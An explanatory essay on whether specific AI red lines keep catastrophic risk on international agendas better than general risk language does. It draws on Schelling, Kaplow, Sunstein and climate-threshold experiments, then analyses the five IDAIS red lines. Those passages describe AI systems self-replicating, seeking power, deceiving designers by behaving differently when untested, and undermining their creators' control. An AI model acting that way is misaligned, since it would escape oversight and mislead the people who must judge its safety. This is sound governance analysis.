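# Fixed red lines as a way to keep catastrophic risk on AI agendas

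## What dilution means and what a red line is

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes mass deaths or an irreversible loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because a system behaves dangerously. In 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi followed. More countries joined, and the agenda grew to include the future of work, innovation and culture. Outside the summits, campaigns about AI now also deal with children's safety, data centres and electricity bills.

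One proposal for keeping catastrophic risk on AI agendas is to fix a few red lines. A red line is a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is meant to hold whatever the benefits of crossing it, such as a rule that no AI system may copy itself without human authorization. Leading scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of expert meetings, proposed a list of red lines in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, urged governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. AI developers have also published danger thresholds for their own models. Proponents hope the red lines will stay fixed even if the rest of the agenda changes.

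### Why agendas broaden

AI has uses in almost every sector, so almost every ministry and interest group has a reason to take part in discussions about it. Hung (2025) contrasts AI with aviation and nuclear technology on this point in *Breaking Down AI Safety*.

Organisers also have reasons to let the newcomers in. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo for people planning future summits, compares three possible scopes. A summit could deal only with the governance of the most capable systems. It could add the opportunities those systems bring, such as faster scientific discovery. Or it could take up AI questions that have little to do with the most capable systems, as Paris did. The narrow version allows concentrated progress on risk, but some invitees may see it as a meeting only about dangers. A wider version attracts more participants, but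 the focus can move from a core group of advanced developers to a much larger group of technology companies, and the talks can be drawn into older arguments, such as how to govern social media.

The memo recommended splitting the summit into two tracks, one for the governance of advanced AI and another, open to more countries, for AI in the public interest. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) repeated that advice after the Paris and Delhi summits, so that wider engagement would not come at the expense of work on the most capable systems. Hosts still set the agenda, so priorities can change from one host to the next.

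Campaigners broaden their agendas for a simpler reason, to gain more supporters. In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht observes that complicated arguments about misuse and loss of control have never caught on as a political platform. Anyone who wants a mass movement will therefore draw on people's existing worries about jobs, inequality, the environment or big technology companies.

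### Dropped, redefined, outnumbered

Agenda broadening means adding other concerns to an agenda that began with catastrophic risk. This is not a loss in itself, but it may bring dilution, in which catastrophic risk loses priority. Dilution can take three forms, which are easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a summit communiqué contains this sentence: "We will work together to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon."

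A year later the drafters may have dropped the concern, though nobody has argued that biological weapons stopped mattering, and written instead, "We will work together to speed the adoption of AI and to meet its demand for energy." Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes a real case, a statement by the G7 group of rich democracies. Its main concerns about AI were power grids and exclusion from the technological revolution, and it did not mention AI-powered biological threats.

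Drafters may also redefine safety, as in "We remain committed to safe AI, meaning AI that is reliable, inclusive and free from bias." The statement keeps the word "safe" but no longer refers to catastrophic risk. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that the term had expanded from human extinction to include algorithmic bias and the lack of diversity in AI-generated images. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, objected that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. People who consider bias a serious harm can still accept his point.

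The third possibility is that other items outnumber the catastrophic risk: "We will address AI's effects on employment, schools, energy prices, artists, small firms, public health, biological weapons and cultural heritage." Biological weapons are now one item of eight. This form of dilution is the hardest to prove, because the text looks complete. Biological weapons get a smaller share of staff, money and negotiating time, but a communiqué does not record those. Hung warns of this, writing that a wide scope with no clear agenda "risks diluting participants' attention".

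### Does a broad coalition cost catastrophic risk its place?

That broadening leads to dilution is a hypothesis about coalitions, and plenty of people who worry about catastrophic risk reject it.

Leicht gives the fullest account of how dilution would happen. Road-safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits and still track their progress by counting deaths, but nobody can measure the risk of extinction this way. Without such a measure, a movement struggles to explain to its members why its demands change from year to year, and related causes with more electoral appeal take it over until it becomes what Leicht calls "an everything bagel of populist commitments". Politicians can then satisfy the movement with AI regulation that may not reduce the danger.

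The opposing view is that catastrophic risk has little priority to lose. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026 by the AI news site Transformer, acknowledges the fear that everyday concerns will push catastrophic risk out of legislation. But it cites a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, ranked last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. On this view, catastrophic risk may need other causes to get onto the agenda at all. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First adds that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that whichever organised constituencies take part will shape the result.

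A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different AI harms. On an index of how willing they were to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) likewise recommends mobilising people on harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, as a route to regulation.

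The trial is evidence about what moves people to act, but not about what law they get, and a public angry about water bills may get a law about water bills. The forum post answers this concern with Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of anger over harm to children and became a broad system of duties for online platforms. The Act is a fair example of a law outgrowing its trigger, but it grew into neighbouring online harms, and biological weapons are further removed from data centres than those harms were from the Act's original concern.

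*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe crowds out concern about everyday harms, using three survey experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants saw headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale and did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. This is reassuring about crowding out, which is a different worry from dilution. The result also concerns individuals, who can worry about two things at once, whereas a two-day summit has to divide its hours. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly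 notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

The best evidence on actual coalitions comes from outside AI. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that mixed different kinds of interests got their way more often than uniform ones on issues that many lobbyists were fighting over, but less often on issues that drew little attention. AI as a whole now looks like an issue that many lobbyists are fighting over, which favours mixed coalitions, but a technical question such as how to test a model for help with pathogens may well draw little attention. Junk also measured only whether a coalition got the policy it wanted, whereas dilution is about whether one member's concern survives inside the coalition,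 even if the coalition wins.

### What makes a prohibition a red line

General risk language, such as "serious harm" or "safe and trustworthy AI", names a danger or a goal without saying what is forbidden, so an inspector could not identify a violation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines by contrast as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions", but shows how easily they can slip back into general language. A ban on "power-seeking" by AI leaves unclear whether it covers a persuasive answer, or a system that obtains more computing power to finish a harmless task for its user. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves actions that a tester can identify. For harder cases, the post suggests marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then working through examples to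 narrow the grey area.

A red line also differs from ordinary regulation, which weighs costs against benefits. Governments allow cars even though they kill people, but require safety tests and inspections. Even an outright ban can come from weighing costs and benefits. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) cites American product bans as precedents, including lawn darts in 1988 and, later, powdered medical gloves. Regulators banned the gloves because they found their risk "unreasonable and substantial", a judgment regulators can reconsider. The prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines come closer to a red line in the strict sense. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, they rest on the claim that some risks are categorically intolerable and should be prohibited rather than managed.

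A red line is most easily confused with a capability threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a model capability, set in advance, at which developers or regulators deem extra safety measures necessary. A developer whose model reaches a threshold has broken no rule, but its policy requires it to strengthen its safeguards or halt, and it can continue once it has met that requirement. Developers have not always distinguished the two terms. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI company Anthropic used "red line" for capabilities that would be too risky under its existing safeguards, and committed itself to building better safeguards for models that had them. Anthropic was therefore using the term for a threshold it was preparing to cross.

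### Lines for people and lines for machines

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group of its advisers that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sorts red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. A use red line restricts what people may do with AI, as the European Union's limits on AI-based video surveillance do. A behaviour red line restricts what the AI system itself may do, even to fulfil a legitimate request. For example, an AI agent must not spy through webcams, even if that would help with its user's task. Many proposals go further and forbid a system from having certain abilities at all.

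The same danger can call for a rule on how people use AI and a rule on how the AI system behaves. For example, one rule forbids a person to use AI to design a biological weapon, and another requires the system to refuse if that person asks.

Use red lines and behaviour red lines are enforced differently because the first bind people and the second bind machines. A use red line works like most law on human conduct. The state cannot test every citizen in advance, so it announces a penalty and punishes offenders, which deters many others. Machines can be tested before they are switched on, and governments already require this of aircraft and nuclear plants. For behaviour red lines, the World Economic Forum piece suggests that governance "might involve" a mix of requirements beforehand and penalties afterwards, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible prevention is. The OECD post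 calls for proof in advance. It argues that a fine cannot undo irreversible harm and may come too late for anyone to collect, which is hard to dispute in the case of loss of control.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions in the jurisdictions it covers deal mainly with how people use general-purpose AI. About half of these use prohibitions are in binding law, and about half specify a way to detect violations. The international debate has instead focused on dangerous capabilities and on requiring developers to show, before release, that a model lacks them.

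According to the World Economic Forum paper, a good red line should be clear enough to measure, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere. The paper lists nine candidates and acknowledges that several fall short of this standard. The list includes self-replication, breaking into computer systems and advice on weapons of mass destruction, but also defamation and discrimination, whose definitions vary from country to country. A list of red lines can therefore also broaden, until most of its items are not about catastrophic risk.

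### Two jobs for one line

A red line can keep a subject on the agenda and can stop the forbidden thing from happening, but it can do either without the other. Governments could repeat a ban on self-replication in every communiqué for ten years while AI systems went on copying themselves. Or developers could build a reliable safeguard into every model, and diplomats might then lose interest and drop the subject without making anyone less safe.

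For behaviour red lines, the gap is currently wide. The World Economic Forum article links to cases in which AI systems had already violated some of its nine lines, or had proved able to in tests. According to the OECD post, developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given line, because the models' inner workings are opaque and determined users keep finding ways around the safeguards. The post still supports requiring such proof. It cites nuclear power, where an operator must demonstrate a very low probability of failure before starting up, even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that reliable.

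### What would count as evidence

The argument for red lines is that, once an agenda has broadened, specific prohibitions protect the priority of catastrophic risk better than general language about risk does, and that this protection justifies the resulting rigidity and loss of support.

A series of texts from the same forum would support the claim if the prohibitions reappeared intact while the general phrases around them softened or vanished. Evidence from outside the texts would be stronger, such as a budget, an inspection, or a developer holding back a profitable model because of a line it drew earlier. The claim would look weaker if prohibitions disappeared as easily as general phrases, if the lists filled up with milder items, or if governments stayed away because the wording was too sharp. Even if specific bans do last longer, their wording may have little to do with it, because the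 governments willing to sign them probably cared more about the danger in the first place.

Even if red lines last, their rigidity could stop them from keeping catastrophic risk on the agenda. Leicht, who fears dilution, also criticizes fixed demands, arguing that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. The researchers who took part in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about red lines for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the research behind more capable AI with little or no human contribution. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it matches the abstract risk behind it. In that case, a line could survive every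 redraft and no longer describe the danger it was meant to address.

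## Why a specific prohibition might hold where general language gives way

The arguments that a red line should outlast general risk language come mostly from law, climate economics and the study of bargaining. Each applies only partly to AI.

### Limits that differ in kind

The oldest argument is about how negotiations end, and comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Most negotiations have a range of outcomes that both sides would prefer to no deal. Anywhere in that range, each side could concede a little more, and the other side knows it, so it is puzzling that the bargaining ever stops.

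Schelling argued that concessions stop where each side expects the other to stop, and that these expectations converge on outcomes that stand out from the alternatives, which he called focal points. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent and retreats to 50 can hold there. If he retreats to 49, the other side assumes that he will keep conceding. Fifty is hardly better than 49 on the merits, but a negotiator at 50 can argue that there is no other obvious place to stop.

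Limits in war work the same way, on this account. Britain and Germany did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War, and Schelling thought the simplicity of "no gas" had a lot to do with restraint of this kind. "Some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. A rule allowing gas only against soldiers, or only for the defender, might have been fairer, but neither side could count on the other to choose the same rule. In the Korean War, both sides could recognise the difference between atomic weapons and all others, but a cap on the size of atomic bombs would have been much harder to maintain.

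A written ban alone does not explain the restraint. All the European participants had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war. Schelling remarks in his later book *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the Protocol only gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, under threat of retaliation in kind. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces the passage.

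A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon resembles "no gas", while a rule that AI should have only a limited role in nuclear command resembles "some gas". Each redraft of the second rule can expand that role slightly without seeming to abandon the limit.

When a government gives up a clear line, others have reason to doubt that it will defend the lines behind it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union take California and then fighting for Texas. He writes that the Soviets could sue for breach of promise, because giving up California had implied that they could have Texas too. A government therefore has a reason to defend a red line that it might not care much about in isolation. One failure can also weaken other red lines. If a developer's system copies itself without authorization and nothing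 happens to the developer, a ban on AI help with biological weapons looks weaker too.

Schelling doubted, though, that a country can give any commitment this status just by announcing it. He thought no number of treaties would tie the United States to Pakistan as firmly as to Great Britain. Similarly, signing a list of AI red lines does not make each one as credible as the US commitment to defend California.

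The bigger problem is that a dangerous ability may have no natural place to set a limit. For recursive self-improvement, the two points that stand out are AI research with no contribution from AI and AI research with no contribution from humans. Developers passed the first long ago, and the second may be too late. Negotiators could limit AI's contribution to 50 per cent because it is a round number, but the danger doesn't change at that point. Schelling himself says that focal points can be arbitrary and unfair, and that the parties may fail to find one. Negotiators who look for limits that are easy to agree on may therefore leave out a grave danger because it grows gradually. A violation could also be harder to detect than a gas attack, which soldiers notice, because a developer can cross a line inside its own data centre.

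### Settling the meaning in advance

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, settles beforehand what the law forbids, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that to a court afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to decide the right limit first. Standards tend to take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what a court would accept and the court has to decide case by case. When people can easily find out what a rule means for something they are about to do, they are also more likely to act as the lawmaker intended.

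Later officials decide what general language means, so "serious harm" in a 2023 summit text will mean whatever officials in 2027 take it to mean. If the AI agenda has broadened by then, those officials will include people from labour and culture ministries, who will have their own reasonable ideas of serious harm. Catastrophic risk can lose its place on the agenda this way without anyone acting in bad faith. A specific prohibition leaves later officials less to decide because its drafters have already specified what it forbids.

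Absolute wording does not by itself make a prohibition a rule. Kaplow distinguishes how simple a law is from when its content is decided. "No AI system may help anyone build a biological weapon" is simple, but it leaves open whether explaining fermentation to a student counts as help. Until somebody settles that, the sentence is a standard, and so are quite a few proposed red lines. Settling such questions takes specialists and months of work, so diplomats with two days for a summit have an obvious reason to prefer wording that leaves them open.

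Rules also forbid some harmless things and allow some harmful ones, and this problem gets worse as circumstances change. Suppose a treaty bans training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The ban would forbid a large, harmless weather model. A few years later, when developers have learned to train more efficiently, it would allow a dangerous model that needs less computing power than the limit.

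The usual remedy for rigidity is to keep the prohibition fixed and let a technical body revise the tests for it. This solves much of the problem, but whoever controls the tests can then make the ban meaningless without changing its wording, and far fewer people read a technical committee's minutes than a summit declaration.

### One ban, several reasons

People who disagree about principles can often agree about a particular case. Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that legal systems depend on this. People in a dispute agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, without settling the deeper theory. When they cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Diplomats who cannot agree often choose vaguer wording instead.

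In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. They addressed the split between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more advanced systems. Stix and Maas recommend such an agreement where the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One candidate is military AI regulation, on which activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together for years. They also point to the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists largely agreed on concrete policy goals, built links with Soviet colleagues, and prepared the ground for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

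A ban on giving AI nuclear launch authority could attract support from people who want it for different reasons. A general may back it to keep launch decisions within the chain of command. A lawyer may want a human to be accountable for those decisions, and a researcher who fears loss of control may not want any AI system to have access to such weapons. None of them has to persuade the others, so newcomers to a broadened agenda can support the ban without making catastrophic risk their first concern.

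Stix and Maas acknowledge that parties who never discussed their reasons do not know how far their agreement extends, so it may break without warning. Suppose tests suggested that an AI system made fewer errors than human officers in judging whether an attack was under way. Someone who had supported the launch ban only from fear of false alarms would have a reason to drop it, but the researcher who feared loss of control would not. Stix and Maas also call such an agreement a stopgap, since signing one early can cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to a better policy.

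They warn most sharply against agreements that settle on a vague principle, such as a duty on developers to ensure responsible AI development. They call this the worst of both worlds, because it discourages open argument about the principle and still produces no action. The case against general risk language is similar.

Abstract agreements can still be useful. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, describes how agreeing on phrases such as "freedom of speech" helps people with very different views make a constitution together. "Safe and trustworthy AI" may help a summit in a similar way. But a constitution usually comes with courts, which decide over decades how its phrases apply to particular cases. A summit communiqué has no court, so the next host can interpret its phrases however it likes.

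### Deletions that people notice

Suppose one year's communiqué says that AI systems must not copy themselves without authorization, and the next year's omits this. A journalist can find the omission with a word search and ask the host who removed the sentence. But if "serious harm" becomes "potential challenges", the host can call it a change of style.

A delegate who wants to remove a specific prohibition has to propose the deletion in front of others who may ask why. The prospect of that question gives some protection to negotiators who want to keep it. Schelling makes a related argument that if a government could cancel a commitment by declaration, the commitment would have been worthless from the start. In 1958, for example, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, could not just have announced that nobody cared about Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast that the United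 States had committed itself to. When a government backs out of a commitment, others begin to doubt its remaining promises.

This protection depends on somebody watching for deletions, and on each text being a revision of the one before. Summit hosts often write a new text from scratch, and if they leave a subject out, no delegate has to propose deleting it. Drafters can also keep an item but weaken it, for example by forbidding self-replication only "without appropriate oversight". The visibility of deletions also makes an item harder to add in the first place, because a government that expects to want it removed in three years has a good reason to keep it out now and avoid the embarrassment.

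### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A red line can only stop people if they can tell where it is. AI developers and governments often know that a danger lies ahead but not where it begins, and Anthropic has had trouble telling whether its models had passed its thresholds.

Suppose a developer gains 10 points from each further step of development and loses 100 if it crosses the line. If it knows that the line lies at step 12, it takes 11 steps and stops. But suppose it knows only that the line is equally likely to lie at any of the next 20 steps. The first step then has a one in 20 chance of crossing the line, so the expected loss is 5. That is less than the gain of 10, so the developer goes ahead.

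Each safe step rules out one possible location for the line and makes the next step riskier. After *k* safe steps, the expected loss from taking another is 100 / (20 − *k*), which reaches the gain of 10 only after ten safe steps. By then the developer has taken a 50% risk of crossing the line.

The developer's plan is sensible, because taking up to ten steps has an expected profit of 27.5 if a crossing ends the game. But the developer would also be better off with a known line, since it would make 95 on average and never cross. The loss of 100 covers only the developer's own loss. If the rest of the world stood to lose far more, the same plan would be terrible for everybody else.

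Governments could change this calculation by setting a red line of their own. A guaranteed fine of 30 for the first step would wipe out the expected profit and stop a developer that an uncertain loss of 100 does not stop. This works only if the fine is guaranteed and someone collects it.

### Two experiments with poker chips

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on a group version of this problem. At the University of Magdeburg in Germany, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend and could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, every member lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of them binding, and then decided how many chips to buy.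 The chips stood for cuts in carbon emissions, though nobody told the students that.

With a known threshold of 150 chips, a fair share is 15 chips and costs €6. If the others buy their share, a player who buys less makes everyone, including himself, lose €15. It is therefore in each player's own interest to cooperate, provided he can trust the others to do the same.

In other groups the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel set it after the players had bought their chips. In that range, each additional €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the 5 cents that every chip pays, so he spends a euro to get 20 cents. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so each player would like someone else to buy it.

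Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game with ten groups each. They varied whether the players knew the threshold and whether they knew the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20 when it was uncertain. When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster, and in each of the two failures one player fell far short of their pledge. When the players did not know the threshold, disaster was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

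The players who did not know the threshold also proposed a higher average target than the other groups, about 167 chips compared with about 150, but they contributed less, buying fewer than 80. At least three quarters of them gave less than they had pledged.

The second experiment tested how much uncertainty it takes to ruin cooperation. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) report results for 500 students, with ten groups of ten for each of five ranges of uncertainty. According to their theory, as long as the others do their part, buying one more €1 chip lowers the risk enough to be worth its price if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips, but not if it is wider.

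| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The results at the two extremes match those of 2012, so the experiments probably share those groups, which would mean that fewer than 900 different students took part.

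For AI, the results suggest that finding out where the danger starts may do more for cooperation than arguing over how bad a catastrophe would be, and that somewhat better tests of dangerous abilities may change nothing. Every group still failed when the range was narrowed from 100 chips to 20, the equivalent of a large scientific improvement.

The experiments do not show that writing down a red line produces cooperation. In the version with a known threshold, the players faced an automatic penalty. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes nature itself as enforcing the agreement. With a red line for AI, by contrast, governments know where the line is because they drew it, but the penalty comes only if somebody imposes it. Climate temperature limits share this weakness, since governments can agree on a number without knowing where the real danger lies. Barrett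 and Dannenberg conclude that where a threshold stays uncertain, treaties need deliberate enforcement, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out.

The students were also equals who played once for real money and could not gain an advantage over a rival by pushing the group into disaster. AI developers are unequal, compete with one another, and can conceal a lot. The game also had no agenda on which other concerns could displace one, so it provides little direct evidence about dilution.

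Giving governments a general warning that a dangerous threshold exists, without saying where, still seems to be better than giving no warning. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews this line of research and reports that players cooperate less when the threshold is uncertain than when it is known, but more than when there is no threshold.

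### Right up to the line, and one more item

If a government forbids one thing, people may conclude that it allows everything just short of that thing. The developer in the arithmetic above behaves this way when it takes all eleven safe steps. The students did the same when they knew that the threshold was 150. The average group bought 151 chips, and more than half the players bought exactly 15.

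Those groups did only the minimum needed, and the groups without a known threshold bought about half as much. General language also gives a developer a lot of latitude, since it is hard to prove that anyone has gone too far. The sensible precaution is to draw the line well before the danger and to keep ordinary regulation in force for conduct that stops short of the line. But this safety margin brings back the haggling that Schelling described, because its width is a matter of degree and a developer can always argue for a slightly narrower one.

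The other objection is that people will want to add to a list of prohibitions. Once a text forbids nine things, supporters of a tenth will ask why theirs is missing, and having already settled on nine is a poor reason to exclude it. Schelling notes that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can add "noise" until it no longer stands out. People who add red lines with good motives may likewise make the original ones stand out less. Because the original items stay in the text word for word, checking for deletions does not reveal that newer items outnumber them.

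Drafters can respond with an entry test, for example one that admits only dangers that could kill very many people or that nobody could reverse. This gives them a reason to exclude defamation, which the World Economic Forum's advisers included among their nine candidates. But the list then depends on words such as "very many" and "reverse", which are standards in Kaplow's sense, and campaigners for a tenth item will argue about what those words mean. Drafters could put the other concerns in a separate document, which would give their supporters something without lengthening the list. That works only if those supporters believe governments will take the second document as seriously as the first.

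## The red lines drawn up by the International Dialogues on AI Safety

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed five red lines for AI, which the Global Call for AI Red Lines later cited. The same series of meetings has produced one statement before Beijing and three since, so anyone can check whether the five prohibitions have changed.

### Who meets and who signs

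The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, also at Tsinghua, is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, joined them at a later meeting in Beijing. The group met again in Venice in September 2024, Shanghai in July 2025 and London in April 2026.

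The Safe AI Forum runs the series. It started as a project of FAR.AI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and became independent in 2025, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced. It has usually worked with local partners, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory for the Shanghai meeting. American philanthropy pays part of the cost. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

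IDAIS's overview of its first four meetings, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists 19 signatories for the Oxford statement, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the heads of FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum. Most of the others are academics. The exceptions include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. The lists include nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

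The signatories cannot bind governments or companies, but they have access to people who can. In Beijing they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' own account, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Zhang, a founder of the dialogues, went further at the Venice meeting. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes him as saying that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements in making policy, though he did not name a policy.

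### What the five lines forbid

At their Oxford meeting, the scientists called for red lines but did not say what they should be. They specified them later, at the Beijing meeting. The table gives the operative words of each red line from the text IDAIS published.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What a tester could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | A second copy, up and running |
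| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | No obvious test |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" | People doing better with the system than without it |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An attack on a test network, completed without help |
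| Deception | Be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" the danger of its crossing the other four lines | Different behaviour when the system believes nobody is testing it |

All five are behaviour red lines, since each restricts the AI system and none restricts its user. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a developer could in principle test for a violation before releasing a system. The line on power seeking forbids only actions, so a system that could take over a company's computers complies with it as long as it doesn't do so.

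Copying is the easiest item to check, because a copy either runs or doesn't, but the exception for "explicit human approval and assistance" is ambiguous. The drafters did not say which human must approve, so a thief who steals a model and tells it to copy itself has given explicit human approval. They also did not say whether approval is enough without assistance. If an engineer tells a system to copy itself and it does all the work alone, it has crossed the line only if the exception requires both. The same sentence covers improvement, and the drafters added that creating a new AI system of similar or greater ability counts too.

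The word "unduly" makes the red line on power seeking almost impossible to apply. If a firm uses an AI system for purchasing, likes the results and puts it in charge of hiring as well, the system has gained influence, but people would disagree about whether it has gained too much.

Researchers can at least study the line on weapons by experiment. They can give one group of people an AI system and another group only the internet, and compare how well they do on related but harmless tasks. Someone still has to decide how large an improvement counts as substantial, and for whom. A novice might improve greatly and still be unable to build anything, while an expert who saves a few weeks might be much more dangerous. The line also mentions violating the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Those treaties bind states, so the line presumably covers helping someone to violate them, which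 would extend the ban from designing such weapons to producing and stockpiling them.

To apply the red line on cyberattacks, a tester has to estimate real losses from a successful attack on a test network, where nobody loses money, and then decide whether those losses would be "serious". A fixed sum would have been a cruder threshold, but an inspector could have applied it.

The deception line has all these problems too, because it concerns the likelihood of crossing the other four. The word "consistently" adds another. A system that misled its developers in one test out of five would not be doing so consistently, but it might need to mislead them only once, in the review before its release.

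In Kaplow's terms, most of the red lines are standards written in the style of rules. The signatories seem to have known this. They asked for methods to make the lines testable before anyone was at meaningful risk of crossing them, and they wanted developers to bear the burden of proof through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

### Did later meetings build on the list?

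The Beijing signatories called their list of red lines "non-exhaustive" and promised that future dialogues would build on it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued six months later in Venice, calls on developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". It adds no sixth line to the Beijing list and does not define that list's terms "unduly" and "substantially".

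Their main addition was a set of early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training or release continued. The signatories also asked for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. These are sensible ways to enforce red lines, but the thresholds can't be set precisely until the red lines are. At Venice, the signatories again put off defining them, asking for "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines".

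The Shanghai meeting discussed deception. Its participants called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, says that much of the statement echoed earlier ones. It highlights a new claim, that some existing systems had already shown the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements had mostly described such dangers as future risks.

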